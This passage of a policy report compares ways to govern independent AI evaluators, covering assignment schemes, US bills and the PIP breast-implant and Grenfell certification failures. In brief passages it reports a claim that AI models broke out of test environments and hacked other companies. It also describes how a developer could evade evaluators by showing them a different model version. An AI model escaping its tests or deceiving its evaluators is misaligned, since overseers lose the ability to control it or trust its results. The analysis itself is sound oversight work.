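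Kalkar and colleagues propose limiting the administrator that assigns evaluators with published rules, fixed terms and separate governance, and keeping it from seeing the findings. These limits should help, but the separation is incomplete. For efficiency, the administrator would operate under the accreditor, and the administrator would also choose the panel that reviews a disputed finding. A developer that thinks the administrator sent it a bad evaluator would have to trust the same administrator to choose a better panel.

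Central bodies also attract people who want to control them or steal from them. Some proposals would copy FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American brokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that a board meant to represent the public can drift from that role as its members' interests change, and that a body with access to every leading lab's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies. An assigner is less exposed than a central laboratory because it doesn't need access to the models, but the accreditor in Kalkar and colleagues' design would be more exposed than an assigner alone because it would receive the full report on every system.

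The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* adds that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an equivalent for frontier AI might start with a handful. It recommends that members have no say over which companies fall under the rules, and that federal review have real force. The small number also matters for funding, because if five companies supply nearly all the money and can leave when they like, the threat of one departure could weaken the whole scheme.

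A neutral body might also assign the wrong expert. Developers are often better than outsiders at judging who understands their systems, and Koivula and Tlaie concede that long partnerships between a company and an evaluator can be more efficient. Kalkar and colleagues propose reasonable safeguards. They would designate evaluators only for particular kinds of work, let specialists bid together, and let developers challenge a poor match. But they also say the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies. After excluding everyone with a conflict of interest, the committee may have only one candidate or none.

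The opt-in fee is the clearinghouse's most serious weakness, because a developer that expects to fail has the best reason not to join. Customers and insurers could treat staying out as a bad sign, but this only works if they care and if most respectable developers have joined. The Washington Examiner piece has a better answer, which is to start with voluntary membership, learn how to run the system and make membership compulsory later. Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory body until 1983, and AI developers may leave far less time for this. A compulsory fee from the start avoids the opt-in problem, provided Congress will pass one.

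AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* accepts the complaint about client-paid evaluators but prefers mandatory liability insurance to a neutral assigner. Insurance would give insurers a financial stake in catching bad systems, because an insurer that misjudges a dangerous developer loses its own money, while a neutral assigner loses at most its reputation. It would do less for a safe developer that an insurer wrongly turns down, since the insurer loses only the premium.

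Nobody has run an assignment scheme for AI evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies they describe don't exist yet. Finance came close to trying one. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the SEC to study the problem of client-paid credit ratings and then, as it judged necessary or appropriate, to set up a system that prevented the seller of a complex security from choosing the agency that rated it. According to the law firm Orrick, the SEC reported on three options in December 2012, one of them assignment, and recommended a roundtable as the next step.

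Supporters can fairly reply that the American licensing schemes for AI evaluators are nearly as untested, and Kalkar and colleagues would phase in requirements as methods improve. A cheap trial would let developers hire their first evaluator as they do now, while a neutral body assigned a second to repeat a random sample of the evaluations. If the assigned evaluators repeatedly failed systems that the hired ones had passed, that would be good evidence for the assignment model. Systems that the assigned evaluators passed but the hired ones had failed would be possible wrongful refusals.

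## The case for government decisions and the case for evaluation without a veto

Whoever pays the evaluator, someone still has to decide what happens when the evaluator finds something bad. An EU notified body can keep some biometric systems off the market by withholding a certificate. Many people who want outside evaluation of AI think no private firm should hold that power. Some would give the release decision to a public authority, while others would leave it with the developer and have evaluators report what they find.

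### Why a public authority might decide

Suppose a model speeds up vaccine research and also makes it slightly easier for someone to build a biological weapon. A good evaluator can estimate both effects. But how much danger the public should accept in return for the vaccines is a political question, and technical skill gives the evaluator no special authority to answer it. Voters can remove a government that gets this wrong, but not an evaluation firm.

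People harmed by a private gatekeeper's mistake might have little legal recourse against it either. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have had licensed IVOs assess the largest AI developers. Victims of a catastrophe could have sued an IVO only for death or serious injury, and only if they proved willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. IVOs under that bill could not block a release themselves, and this much protection from lawsuits would be hard to defend if they could.

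A government evaluator also doesn't need repeat business from developers, and it might not be slower than a private one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a policy blueprint that relies on private evaluators, points out that with only about five frontier labs, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. This weakens the argument that an agency could never hire enough experts, because assessing five companies would take far fewer of them than assessing every field that uses AI.

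Political support for a government role grew in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a legal duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Two days later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to the Senate's leaders. They cited a summer of incidents involving groups of AI agents, as well as several whistleblowers, and asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits, evaluation before internal use as well as before release, and freedom for states to go further.

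The letter calls for public standards and independent audits, but not for government approval of each model. A licensed private evaluator that applied the government's standards would satisfy it, so someone could accept the whole letter and still disagree that officials should decide each release.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three main proposals by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them for Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ on who does the testing and on what happens if the government does nothing.

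| Proposal | Who evaluates | When a developer may release a model |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | IVOs | Only after approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | When it meets government standards, unless the Commerce Secretary blocks it |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | IVOs | Unless the government blocks it |

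The MONITOR Act is the clearest example of the view that government should decide, because it would create a full licensing regime for advanced models. But private evaluators would supply much of the evidence, so the government's decision would depend on the quality of their work. It would still matter whether the evaluators are competent and how they are paid, even if an official gives the approval.

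The SAFE AI Act would go further by having government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before any internal or external deployment. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) said in September that "truly independent monitors" inside the companies were one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, although the SAFE AI draft comes closer to that than his own bill does.

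Testing before internal use matters because a model can do damage before anyone releases it. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes her complaint that companies' models were breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies. An evaluator who arrives shortly before a launch would be too late to prevent that. The drawback is that evaluators who work beside a developer's staff every day may come to see problems the way the staff do, even if the government pays them.

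The draft would also let the Commerce Department's AI safety center, CAISI, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider that delay the draft's biggest problem.

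### How the FRONTIER Act changed

The FRONTIER Act started as a bipartisan bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors in July, three Republicans and three Democrats, with Representative Jay Obernolte first. The bill succeeded the June draft of the Great American AI Act and kept that draft's licensed evaluators, but gave more detail and applied the duty to fewer companies.

Only "very large" frontier developers would have had to hire an IVO. These were companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in such spending, would have needed only a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety framework. So a company with $2 billion in revenue and $4 billion in spending could have picked its own unlicensed auditor,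 on much the same terms as in Illinois.

As in the June draft, the company would have chosen its own IVO and received a report at least twice a year. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have received each report at the same time. The company would then have had 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO seven days to give its opinion on the plan. Unlike the June draft, the text required a redacted report to be posted online within 30 days of the company receiving the original. It banned results-based pay for the yearly auditor but left the rules on IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary.

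No IVO could have stopped a release. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it had 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model. A catastrophic risk meant a risk that the model would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The Secretary had to consult the Under Secretary but did not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

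According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would have lasted 45 days and a final order 90, for a total of 135 days if the Secretary issued one of each. The Secretary could have renewed a final order only after making a new finding. The leading labs release models so quickly that even a temporary order could have outlasted a model's commercial life. The developer could have sought a quick hearing and then gone to court.

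Supporters of licensed private evaluators liked this arrangement. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom praised "a competitive market of independent verifiers" that the government could count on. The bill would also have required the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report each year on how many IVOs existed, whether they could meet demand, what kept new ones out and how independent they were. Few of the other proposals include such a useful way to find out whether the system works.

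The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Trahan's office named Illinois's SB 315 as one of the laws that version targeted. Trahan's revised bill doesn't override stronger state laws. It keeps the IVOs and the power to block, and it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not formally joined it by early December, so the SAFE AI draft, which had one Republican backer, was then the only bipartisan proposal.

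The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on the same kind of evaluator, but a slow or understaffed regulator would make different mistakes under each. MONITOR keeps a model unreleased until somebody approves it, so neglect would hold back safe models, while FRONTIER leaves a model available until somebody blocks it, so neglect would leave dangerous models available. Which mistake is worse depends on how dangerous the typical model is. I expect most readers would accept some delay for a model that could help kill thousands of people, but the same rule would be hard to justify for a chatbot with a new voice.

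### What the White House already does

Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, although that approach is officially voluntary. An executive order of 2 June led to a framework under which developers can give the government early access to frontier models, so officials can review them before wider release.

The administration kept the framework confidential. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, as far apart politically as Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress, asked the president to publish it. They argued that early access carries the power to "deny or restrict access for the general public". A developer that wants federal contracts, or wants to avoid a fight with the White House, may not feel free to release a model that officials have asked it to hold back.

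A voluntary review can therefore work as a veto, and secrecy makes a wrongful refusal worse for the developer, who can't easily show that officials misapplied a standard if nobody may discuss it in public. The July FRONTIER Act would have partly addressed this problem by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An informal request would have had no legal force on those grounds.

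The best objection to government decisions is that every model would depend on one decision-maker, which may be short of staff or under political pressure. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a federal gate is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. The White House reportedly asked the center's officials for informal reports, which shows how political pressure might begin. An administration could approve a risky model to stay ahead of China, or hold up a safe one because it dislikes the company. No second government agency would test the same model and reach its own conclusion.

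Supporters can reply that public standards, written reasons and access to a court would limit these abuses. That seems right, but it is an argument for a well-designed law. The confidential framework shows how a government may behave without one.

### Why evaluators might report without a veto

The first argument for evaluation without a veto is that there is no agreed pass mark. When Marram's chemistry assistant gave dangerous help in 4 of 500 attempts, the number, the method and the trick that worked were all useful. A report can include all three, but most of that information is lost if the evaluator gives only a "pass" or "fail".

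Evaluators' mistakes also do less harm when they have no veto. A developer that gets an unfair report can publish a rebuttal or hire a second evaluator while its product stays on sale. Several evaluators can examine the same model, so an unusually strict one should stand out. If each of them could block the release, every additional evaluator would add delay and another chance of a wrongful refusal.

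The White House accord of 29 September comes close to this approach. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) explains that the accord calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check whether the controls work. The outside evaluator doesn't decide whether the model is released. The developer's own teams deal with the risks found, and an independent committee of its board oversees the findings and the response.

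The accord does not define who qualifies as an evaluator, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that helped design the controls it is now judging, accepts a narrow scope and writes a favorable report. Customers might take that report as an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of evaluators' work. (Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from strict qualifications, but the gap is real.)

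In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the White House had set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 4 December, according to Hashim and colleagues, the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. California's agency has until 2028 to write its criteria for IVOs, and Congress has not passed a licensing law. Developers will therefore probably have to choose quickly among evaluators that no American government has licensed for this work. The short deadline also gives a developer that wants a lenient evaluator a good excuse for hiring whoever is available.

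### Critics of evaluation without a veto

Some critics think even this much evaluation could favor large companies. The 9 September letter warned that a framework shared only with the biggest AI companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source labs, invite regulatory capture and entrench the leaders' models. A company that helped shape the tests knows better than a newcomer how to prepare for them. Publishing the framework would remove much of that advantage, but not the cost of being evaluated. Desai, who favors independent evaluation, warns that a process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market.

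In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of the tech industry group NetChoice objected that the June draft's audits could put trade secrets and private records at risk. Removing the veto doesn't reduce this risk, because an evaluator needs the same access to write a good report as it would to make a decision. Confidentiality rules help, but if they are too strict, the public can't tell what the evaluator looked at.

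Other critics fear that evaluation will protect companies from the consequences of releasing dangerous models. The original SB 813 would have given this kind of protection through its presumption of reasonable care. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, would attach consequences to a developer's other duties. If a favorable report weakens that liability, developers have more reason to shop for one.

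The report could also make it harder for the government to intervene. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers could make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim was criticizing one draft, but the objection applies to any law that replaces an existing power to intervene with a duty to be evaluated.

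The best objection to evaluation without a veto is that a report protects nobody unless someone acts on it. A developer in a close race can read that its model helps with cyberattacks, promise improvements and release it anyway. Customers, insurers and courts may punish the developer later, which works tolerably well for harms small enough to compensate but badly for a catastrophe. An emergency power like the one in the July FRONTIER Act would fill part of this gap by letting the government step in for the worst cases, while evaluators would still only report. Someone who opposes private vetoes for fear of wrongful refusals could probably accept this power if it were rarely used.

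### Where the views part

All of these views accept that outsiders should examine advanced AI. They part on four points.

The first issue is competence. Supporters of licensing want a public body to check an evaluator before it starts work, and supporters of assignment would also match the evaluator's skills to each job. If the government does the testing itself, no higher body needs to accredit its evaluators. People who want evaluators to report without holding a veto can rely more on readers to judge the evaluator's competence, but many readers lack the knowledge to do so.

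The two approaches also differ in who pays for evaluation. Besides the client-pays and assignment models, taxpayers could pay for government testing, or the government could charge developers a fee. Under the accord, developers hire their own evaluators, so an evaluator without a veto can still lose a client by writing a harsh report.

Access for small developers depends on whom the rules cover. The July FRONTIER Act exempted them by setting high thresholds, and a fund could charge them less. A voluntary system lets them opt out, but that helps little if large customers won't buy from a developer without a report.

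Finally, a developer refused by the government can challenge the order in court, if the law provides for an order and the government uses it instead of an informal request. The American laws and bills contain much less about what happens when a private evaluator is wrong or slow. If nobody has a veto, there is no refusal to appeal, but a mistaken report can still drive away a small developer's customers, and the developer would need some way to get the report corrected.

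## How a certified breast implant maker deceived its notified body

The best-known failure of an EU notified body involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in southern France that made silicone breast implants. PIP needed a notified body's certificates before it could put the CE mark on its implants and sell them in the EU. It hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification group, which kept PIP certified for more than 12 years. For over seven of those years, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheap gel it had never declared.

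As in the licensing schemes for AI evaluators, a public authority had designated TÜV, and the client chose it and paid it.

Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, reports that PIP sold nearly a million defective implants between 2001 and 2010, and puts the number of victims at 400,000, most of them in Latin America. An earlier estimate, in Jeanneaud (2013), was 300,000 women in 65 countries. About 30,000 women in France had PIP implants, and more than half had them removed. By 2015 the French health authorities had counted 7,500 women with problems such as leaking gel, infection or inflammation. PIP used industrial-grade gel to save money. According to Medical Xpress' *Breast implant victims win payout from German safety body* (2017), it cost about a seventh as much as medical-grade gel.

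### What TÜV Rheinland checked

The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, gave one of the fullest accounts of the case in a judgment that drew on the criminal investigation of PIP. PIP had asked TÜV to assess its quality system for designing, making and inspecting implants, and to examine its design dossier. TÜV approved the quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, PIP submitted the design of its silicone implant on 25 February 2004, and TÜV certified it 19 days later. TÜV issued a second design certificate in May 2009.

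PIP stated in its dossier that the implants contained a gel from NuSil, an American supplier. TÜV reviewed the dossier and audited PIP's management system, but it never tested an implant. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) replies that EU law required it to certify the quality system for this type of device, and that it did so.

The law did let TÜV go further. Under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices, a notified body had to inspect the manufacturer regularly and "may" also visit without warning and run tests while there. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof (2015), quoted these rules in one of the later lawsuits.

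TÜV's auditors made 13 visits between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. A commercial court in Toulon later criticized TÜV for telling PIP's management in advance about its almost yearly inspections. TÜV told the Cour de cassation that its job on these visits was to check by sampling that PIP ordered, received, inspected and stored its raw materials as the quality system required. It said auditors would do this by reviewing documents, questioning staff or following randomly chosen batches.

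### The record that PIP did not falsify

The criminal investigation dated the use of the undeclared gel to October 2002, the month TÜV first renewed its approval. PIP gave the auditors a complete set of papers, including batch records and production instructions, that described implants filled with NuSil gel. It deleted purchases of the undeclared gel from its computerized records. When employees heard an audit was coming, they hid the gel itself.

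However, PIP didn't falsify its records of buying NuSil, the approved gel. Those purchases dropped sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought none, yet it made about 20,000 of the implants that year. If an average implant holds 300 ml, that many would need about 6,000 litres of gel. Leftover stock could hardly have covered that after two years of falling purchases.

TÜV argued that this is only obvious in hindsight. PIP bought many raw materials, including other NuSil products, and made several kinds of implant. To find the gap, an auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, work out how much of it the year's production needed, and allow for stock and cancelled orders. TÜV said that nobody would do this without a reason for suspicion. The argument has some merit, because a sample of purchase orders contains only purchases that happened. An auditor could check 50 genuine orders,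 find nothing wrong, and never notice that there were no orders for the most important ingredient.

But the French judges had statements from TÜV's own auditors, who had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. The auditors had also inspected PIP's purchasing department on visits between November 2004 and February 2009. The judges added that TÜV could simply have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

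There had been other warnings, though it is less clear that TÜV should have acted on them. The US authorities refused to approve PIP's silicone implants in May 2000, but nobody told TÜV. France suspended the implants in December 2000 and lifted the suspension four months later, after PIP sent supporting documents. British authorities told their German counterparts about ruptures. TÜV answered that the rupture rate reported for PIP's silicone implants from 2002 to 2007, about 0.04%, was in line with other makers' rates and rose only at the end of 2009. However, DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) cites a British report that put PIP's rupture rate at double the usual one. The Cour de cassation did not need to settle this argument, because it considered the purchasing records enough.

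### Who found out

Doctors noticed that PIP implants were rupturing unusually often. On 16 and 17 March 2010 the French medical safety agency, then called AFSSAPS, inspected PIP and found that many implants contained a different gel from the one in the dossier. TÜV suspended PIP's certificates only after the agency had exposed the fraud. PIP went into liquidation on 30 March. The health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution.

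A two-day government inspection found what 13 private audits had missed. This is only weak evidence in favor of government evaluators, because the agency inspected PIP when the ruptures were already attracting attention, whereas TÜV's auditors were on routine visits. The French authorities were also responsible for monitoring the market throughout the fraud, and TÜV says that PIP deceived them for years as well.

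In December 2013 a criminal court in Marseille convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, and four other managers. Claims Journal (2013) reported that Mas received four years in prison and a fine of €75,000, and that the court also considered TÜV a victim of his fraud. An appeal court upheld the convictions in 2016. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the company's status as a victim became final in 2018. The civil courts then had to decide whether TÜV could still be liable for failing to notice the fraud.

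### The Schmitt ruling and the German cases

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud came to light. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV. Two lower courts ruled on her case in 2013 and 2014, and in April 2015 the Bundesgerichtshof asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive required of a notified body.

The EU court answered on 16 February 2017. According to the summary in European Court of Justice (2017), a notified body is "not under a general obligation" to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But when there is evidence that a device may not comply with the directive, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties. The court left it to national courts to decide whether TÜV was liable.

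The Bundesgerichtshof ruled against Schmitt in its final decision on 22 June 2017. According to DW's *German can't claim compensation over faulty breast implants*, the court held that certifiers like TÜV do not have to inspect the quality of the products themselves and may rely on the manufacturer's data.

Germany's Bundesgerichtshof (2020) ruled on 27 February 2020 that a patient can in principle sue a notified body, because the certification rules exist to protect patients and the notified body shares that task with the manufacturer. Claimants still had to prove that TÜV had done something wrong, and none succeeded. In June 2020 another German woman lost at the EU court, in a case about PIP's insurance. TÜV counts more than 240 German decisions in its favor. The last German claim ended with a September 2023 judgment from Darmstadt, which was final by November. Courts in Belgium, Italy and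 Spain also rejected claims.

### The French cases

French courts changed their minds several times:

- On 14 November 2013 the Toulon commercial court held TÜV liable to hundreds of women and six foreign distributors. It said, as Jeanneaud reported, that TÜV had "neglected its duties of checking and vigilance".
- On 2 July 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned that judgment. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) noted that hundreds of women would have to pay their damages back.
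- On 20 January 2017 the Toulon court, in new cases, ordered TÜV to pay 20,000 women a provisional €3,000 each, or €60 million in total.
- On 10 October 2018 the Cour de cassation set aside the 2015 decision and ordered a retrial, as Hielard and Taix (2018) reported. The retrial went to the appeal court in Paris.
- In January 2021 the appeal court in Versailles ruled for TÜV in a case brought by more than 200 women living in Sweden.
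- On 11 February 2021 the Aix court, which had cleared TÜV in 2015, upheld the Toulon judgments of 2017. In a press release, Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), it accepted claims from 13,456 women. It turned away 6,205 others because their documents didn't establish that they had the model TÜV had certified.
- In May 2021 the Paris court held TÜV liable, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010.

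Within five months, these three appeal courts had each reached a different result on the same company, auditors and fraud. The Cour de cassation ruled on all three decisions on 25 May 2023. It definitively confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance, and that its French subsidiary, which had helped with the audits, was also liable. It overturned the whole Versailles decision and the Paris court's time limit.

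The Cour de cassation also found a contradiction in the Aix judgment. The Aix court had held TÜV liable for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and, on its own reasoning, TÜV should have noticed the fraud at the audit of 24 to 26 November 2004. A woman who had her operation in 2003 can't easily argue that an alert auditor in 2004 would have protected her. The Cour de cassation sent the remaining questions to the appeal court in Lyon, whose judgments the parties can appeal again.

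Courts kept awarding money in the meantime. In January 2023 the Toulon court awarded another 7,000 women €2,500 each, according to La Nación's *Tribunal francés condena a indemizar a otras 7.000 demandantes por prótesis PIP*. A few weeks later the Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) describes a January 2024 ruling for 605 of 1,319 claimants, most of them British. The Cour de cassation ruled on the case again on 31 January and 5 June 2024. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2026) cites no later PIP rulings. It summarizes these two as holding that the certifier could be liable because it should have carried out unannounced or targeted inspections that could have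 detected the defect.

French and German judges applied the same EU ruling but disagreed about what counts as a warning sign. TÜV argued that it must be a fact the notified body already knows. On that reading, an auditor who never compares gel purchases with implants made never has to start, so auditors can reduce their duties by noticing less. The French courts counted a fact that was in front of the auditors, whether or not they noticed it. The French reading is more persuasive for 2004, when the auditors were in the purchasing department and PIP had bought no approved gel all year. But the French argument would have been much weaker if TÜV had never looked at purchasing, so this reading also rewards auditors for checking less.

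### New rules for notified bodies

The EU began changing its rules before the courts had settled anything. On 24 September 2013 the European Commission adopted two texts, the first a binding regulation on how countries designate notified bodies for medical devices. Until then, each country had assessed its own applicants, and a body approved by a lax authority could certify devices for the whole EU. The regulation introduced joint assessments, in which experts from two other member states and the Commission also take part.

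The second text was a recommendation on how notified bodies should work. Under it, they should make an unannounced audit at least once every three years, and more often for high-risk devices. At least two auditors should go and test a sample of recent production. They should also compare the amount of approved raw material the manufacturer had made or bought with the number of finished products, a check that would have exposed PIP.

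A recommendation is not binding, though. After the EU court's 2017 ruling, a manufacturer could ask why it had to accept and pay for surprise visits if the directive contained no general duty to make them. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported uncertainty about whether notified bodies still had to make surprise visits.

The EU removed that doubt with the Medical Device Regulation, which it adopted less than two months after the ruling and applied from May 2021. Notified bodies must now make unannounced audits at least once every five years and test a sample of devices or of material from the production line. For devices in the highest risk class, which includes breast implants, they must also check essential parts and materials, including quantities where appropriate. Joint assessments continue under the regulation.

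The binding five-year interval is longer than the three years in the recommendation. PIP's fraud ran for more than seven years, so under the five-year rule a notified body that did only the minimum would have made at least one surprise visit during the fraud, but perhaps not until the fifth year. The regulation also made certification slower and more expensive, including for honest manufacturers.

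### Narrow mandate, weak incentive or fraud

TÜV's defence rests largely on its narrow mandate, which can only partly explain why it missed the fraud. Its job under EU law was to certify a quality system, and a quality system can look excellent on paper while the factory uses the wrong gel. The German judgments support this explanation, and the new duties to test samples and compare quantities address the problem directly. But the old directive already allowed surprise visits and tests, and TÜV's auditors had access to the one record that would have revealed PIP's fraud.

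The client-pays model could plausibly explain why TÜV made so little use of its powers, since PIP was a long-standing customer, but the evidence is thin. The French judgments rest on a lack of vigilance, and the Cour de cassation did not find that TÜV had been lenient with PIP to keep its fees. A salaried government inspector with many factories to visit might have accepted the same tidy paperwork.

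The reforms did least about this possible cause, since manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body. Joint assessments make it harder for a weak notified body to get or keep its designation. The 2017 regulation also sets a general rule that the same person should not lead a manufacturer's audits for more than three years in a row, and it requires notified bodies to tell one another when a manufacturer withdraws an application. The French damages probably changed TÜV's incentives more than any of these rules, because they made a wrongful approval expensive, though liability on that scale can also make evaluators too cautious.

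Deliberate fraud is the only explanation the criminal courts confirmed, and it explains why the documents agreed with each other. An announced audit is a reasonable way to catch an honest company's mistakes, but it works badly against a company that uses the notice to clear away evidence. Surprise visits and sample tests are the right remedy. The French judges thought a surprise visit would necessarily have exposed PIP, because its employees hid the gel only when they knew auditors were coming. A more careful fraudster could keep the evidence hidden all year, or buy enough of the approved material to make the records look right, but this would reduce the savings that motivated the fraud.

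The assignment model for AI evaluators would mainly address their financial incentives. If a neutral body had chosen and paid PIP's auditors but sent them with the same instructions and advance notice, they would probably have seen the same documents and the same clean storeroom. They might have asked more questions about the purchases, but the power to arrive unannounced and cut open an implant would have helped more than changing who chose and paid them.

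### What carries over to AI evaluators

The closest American equivalent of TÜV's job is the yearly audit in Illinois's SB 315, which doesn't require a test of the product either. A developer could show the auditor complete and convincing records of safety tests on one version of a model while its customers use another. This might happen on purpose, as it did at PIP, or because a product team loosened a filter to save money without telling anyone.

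California's rule that auditors must report gaps in their access helps when a developer openly refuses to hand something over. It wouldn't have helped with PIP, because TÜV's auditors thought they had seen everything they needed.

Surprise checks should be easier for AI than for implants, at least once a model is on sale. An evaluator can open an ordinary account under another name, repeat some of its earlier tests and compare the answers with those from the version it evaluated. It could do this every week without travelling. But it needs the developer's help to reach a model used only inside the company. Several of the bills in Congress would have evaluators examine models before release or internal use, when they depend most on what the developer chooses to give them.

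PIP's purchasing records also have a possible counterpart in an AI developer's computing bills. The records of NuSil purchases were useful because PIP kept them for another reason and an outside supplier could confirm them. If a developer rents its computers, its bills come from outside as well. An evaluator could compare them with the training runs the developer has declared and ask about any large amount of computing those runs don't explain. A developer that owns its data centers could hide more. This check would reveal an undeclared model, but it can't show whether a declared one is safe.

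PIP is a single case, famous because it went so badly, so it can't show how many frauds notified bodies caught or deterred. AI evaluation may also be harder than checking implants. PIP knew what was in its implants, and a laboratory could have compared the gel with the one in the dossier. An AI developer may not know what its model can do, so an evaluator with full access and a cooperative client could still miss a danger. Judging from PIP alone would also understate the downsides of stricter checks, because the case includes no honest manufacturer that lost a year, or its business, to a suspicious notified body.

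## Can accreditation tell a competent AI evaluator from an incompetent one?

A public authority had judged TÜV Rheinland fit to certify breast implants, and TÜV still missed PIP's fraud for years. Most plans for AI evaluators nevertheless rely on a higher body to recognize competence. California, for example, will judge IVOs partly on their expertise, methods and independence. Accreditors did a similar job in British construction and for American voting machines. In both cases, organizations with serious weaknesses did a great deal of work before the public learned of those weaknesses.

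### The accreditor behind the Grenfell certificates

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. It spread up the outside of the building through cladding panels made by Arconic. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a certifier that manufacturers pay, had issued a certificate for the panels in 2008. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a privatized government laboratory, had run large-scale fire tests on walls containing two brands of insulation, Kingspan's K15 and Celotex's RS5000. Both held accreditation from the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), the BBA under ISO/IEC 17065 and BRE under ISO/IEC 17025.

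The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, which published its final report in September 2024, found serious failings at both. The BBA never asked how the panels burned in the "cassette" form that the builders used at Grenfell. It also certified K15 with a fire rating that no test supported. At BRE, the manager of the test hall advised Celotex how to improve its wall after a failed test. He also knew the second wall contained extra boards that the test report didn't mention.

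UKAS had a reasonable policy for catching this sort of thing. It visited accredited organizations every year and aimed to examine each of their activities at least once every four years. But it assessed the BBA's work on walls and cladding only once between 2008 and 2016, and it has a record of watching only one of BRE's large-scale fire tests from the same nine years.

More visits might not have helped much, because UKAS mainly checked whether the BBA had followed the steps in its contracts with manufacturers. Arconic's contract described those steps in phrases as short as "behaviour under fire". An assessor could confirm that the BBA had a step about fire, but could not tell what the step required or whether the staff had done it well.

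The visits after the fire are even more worrying than the missed visits, which scheduling can explain. In July and August 2017, UKAS assessors went back to examine the BBA's work on the panels, knowing about the fire and a complaint that the BBA lacked competence. They had the right file, but they still reported that suitable test data supported the certificate, and failed to notice that Arconic's fire certificates covered only panels fixed with rivets. The lead assessor had worked for the BBA until 2012.

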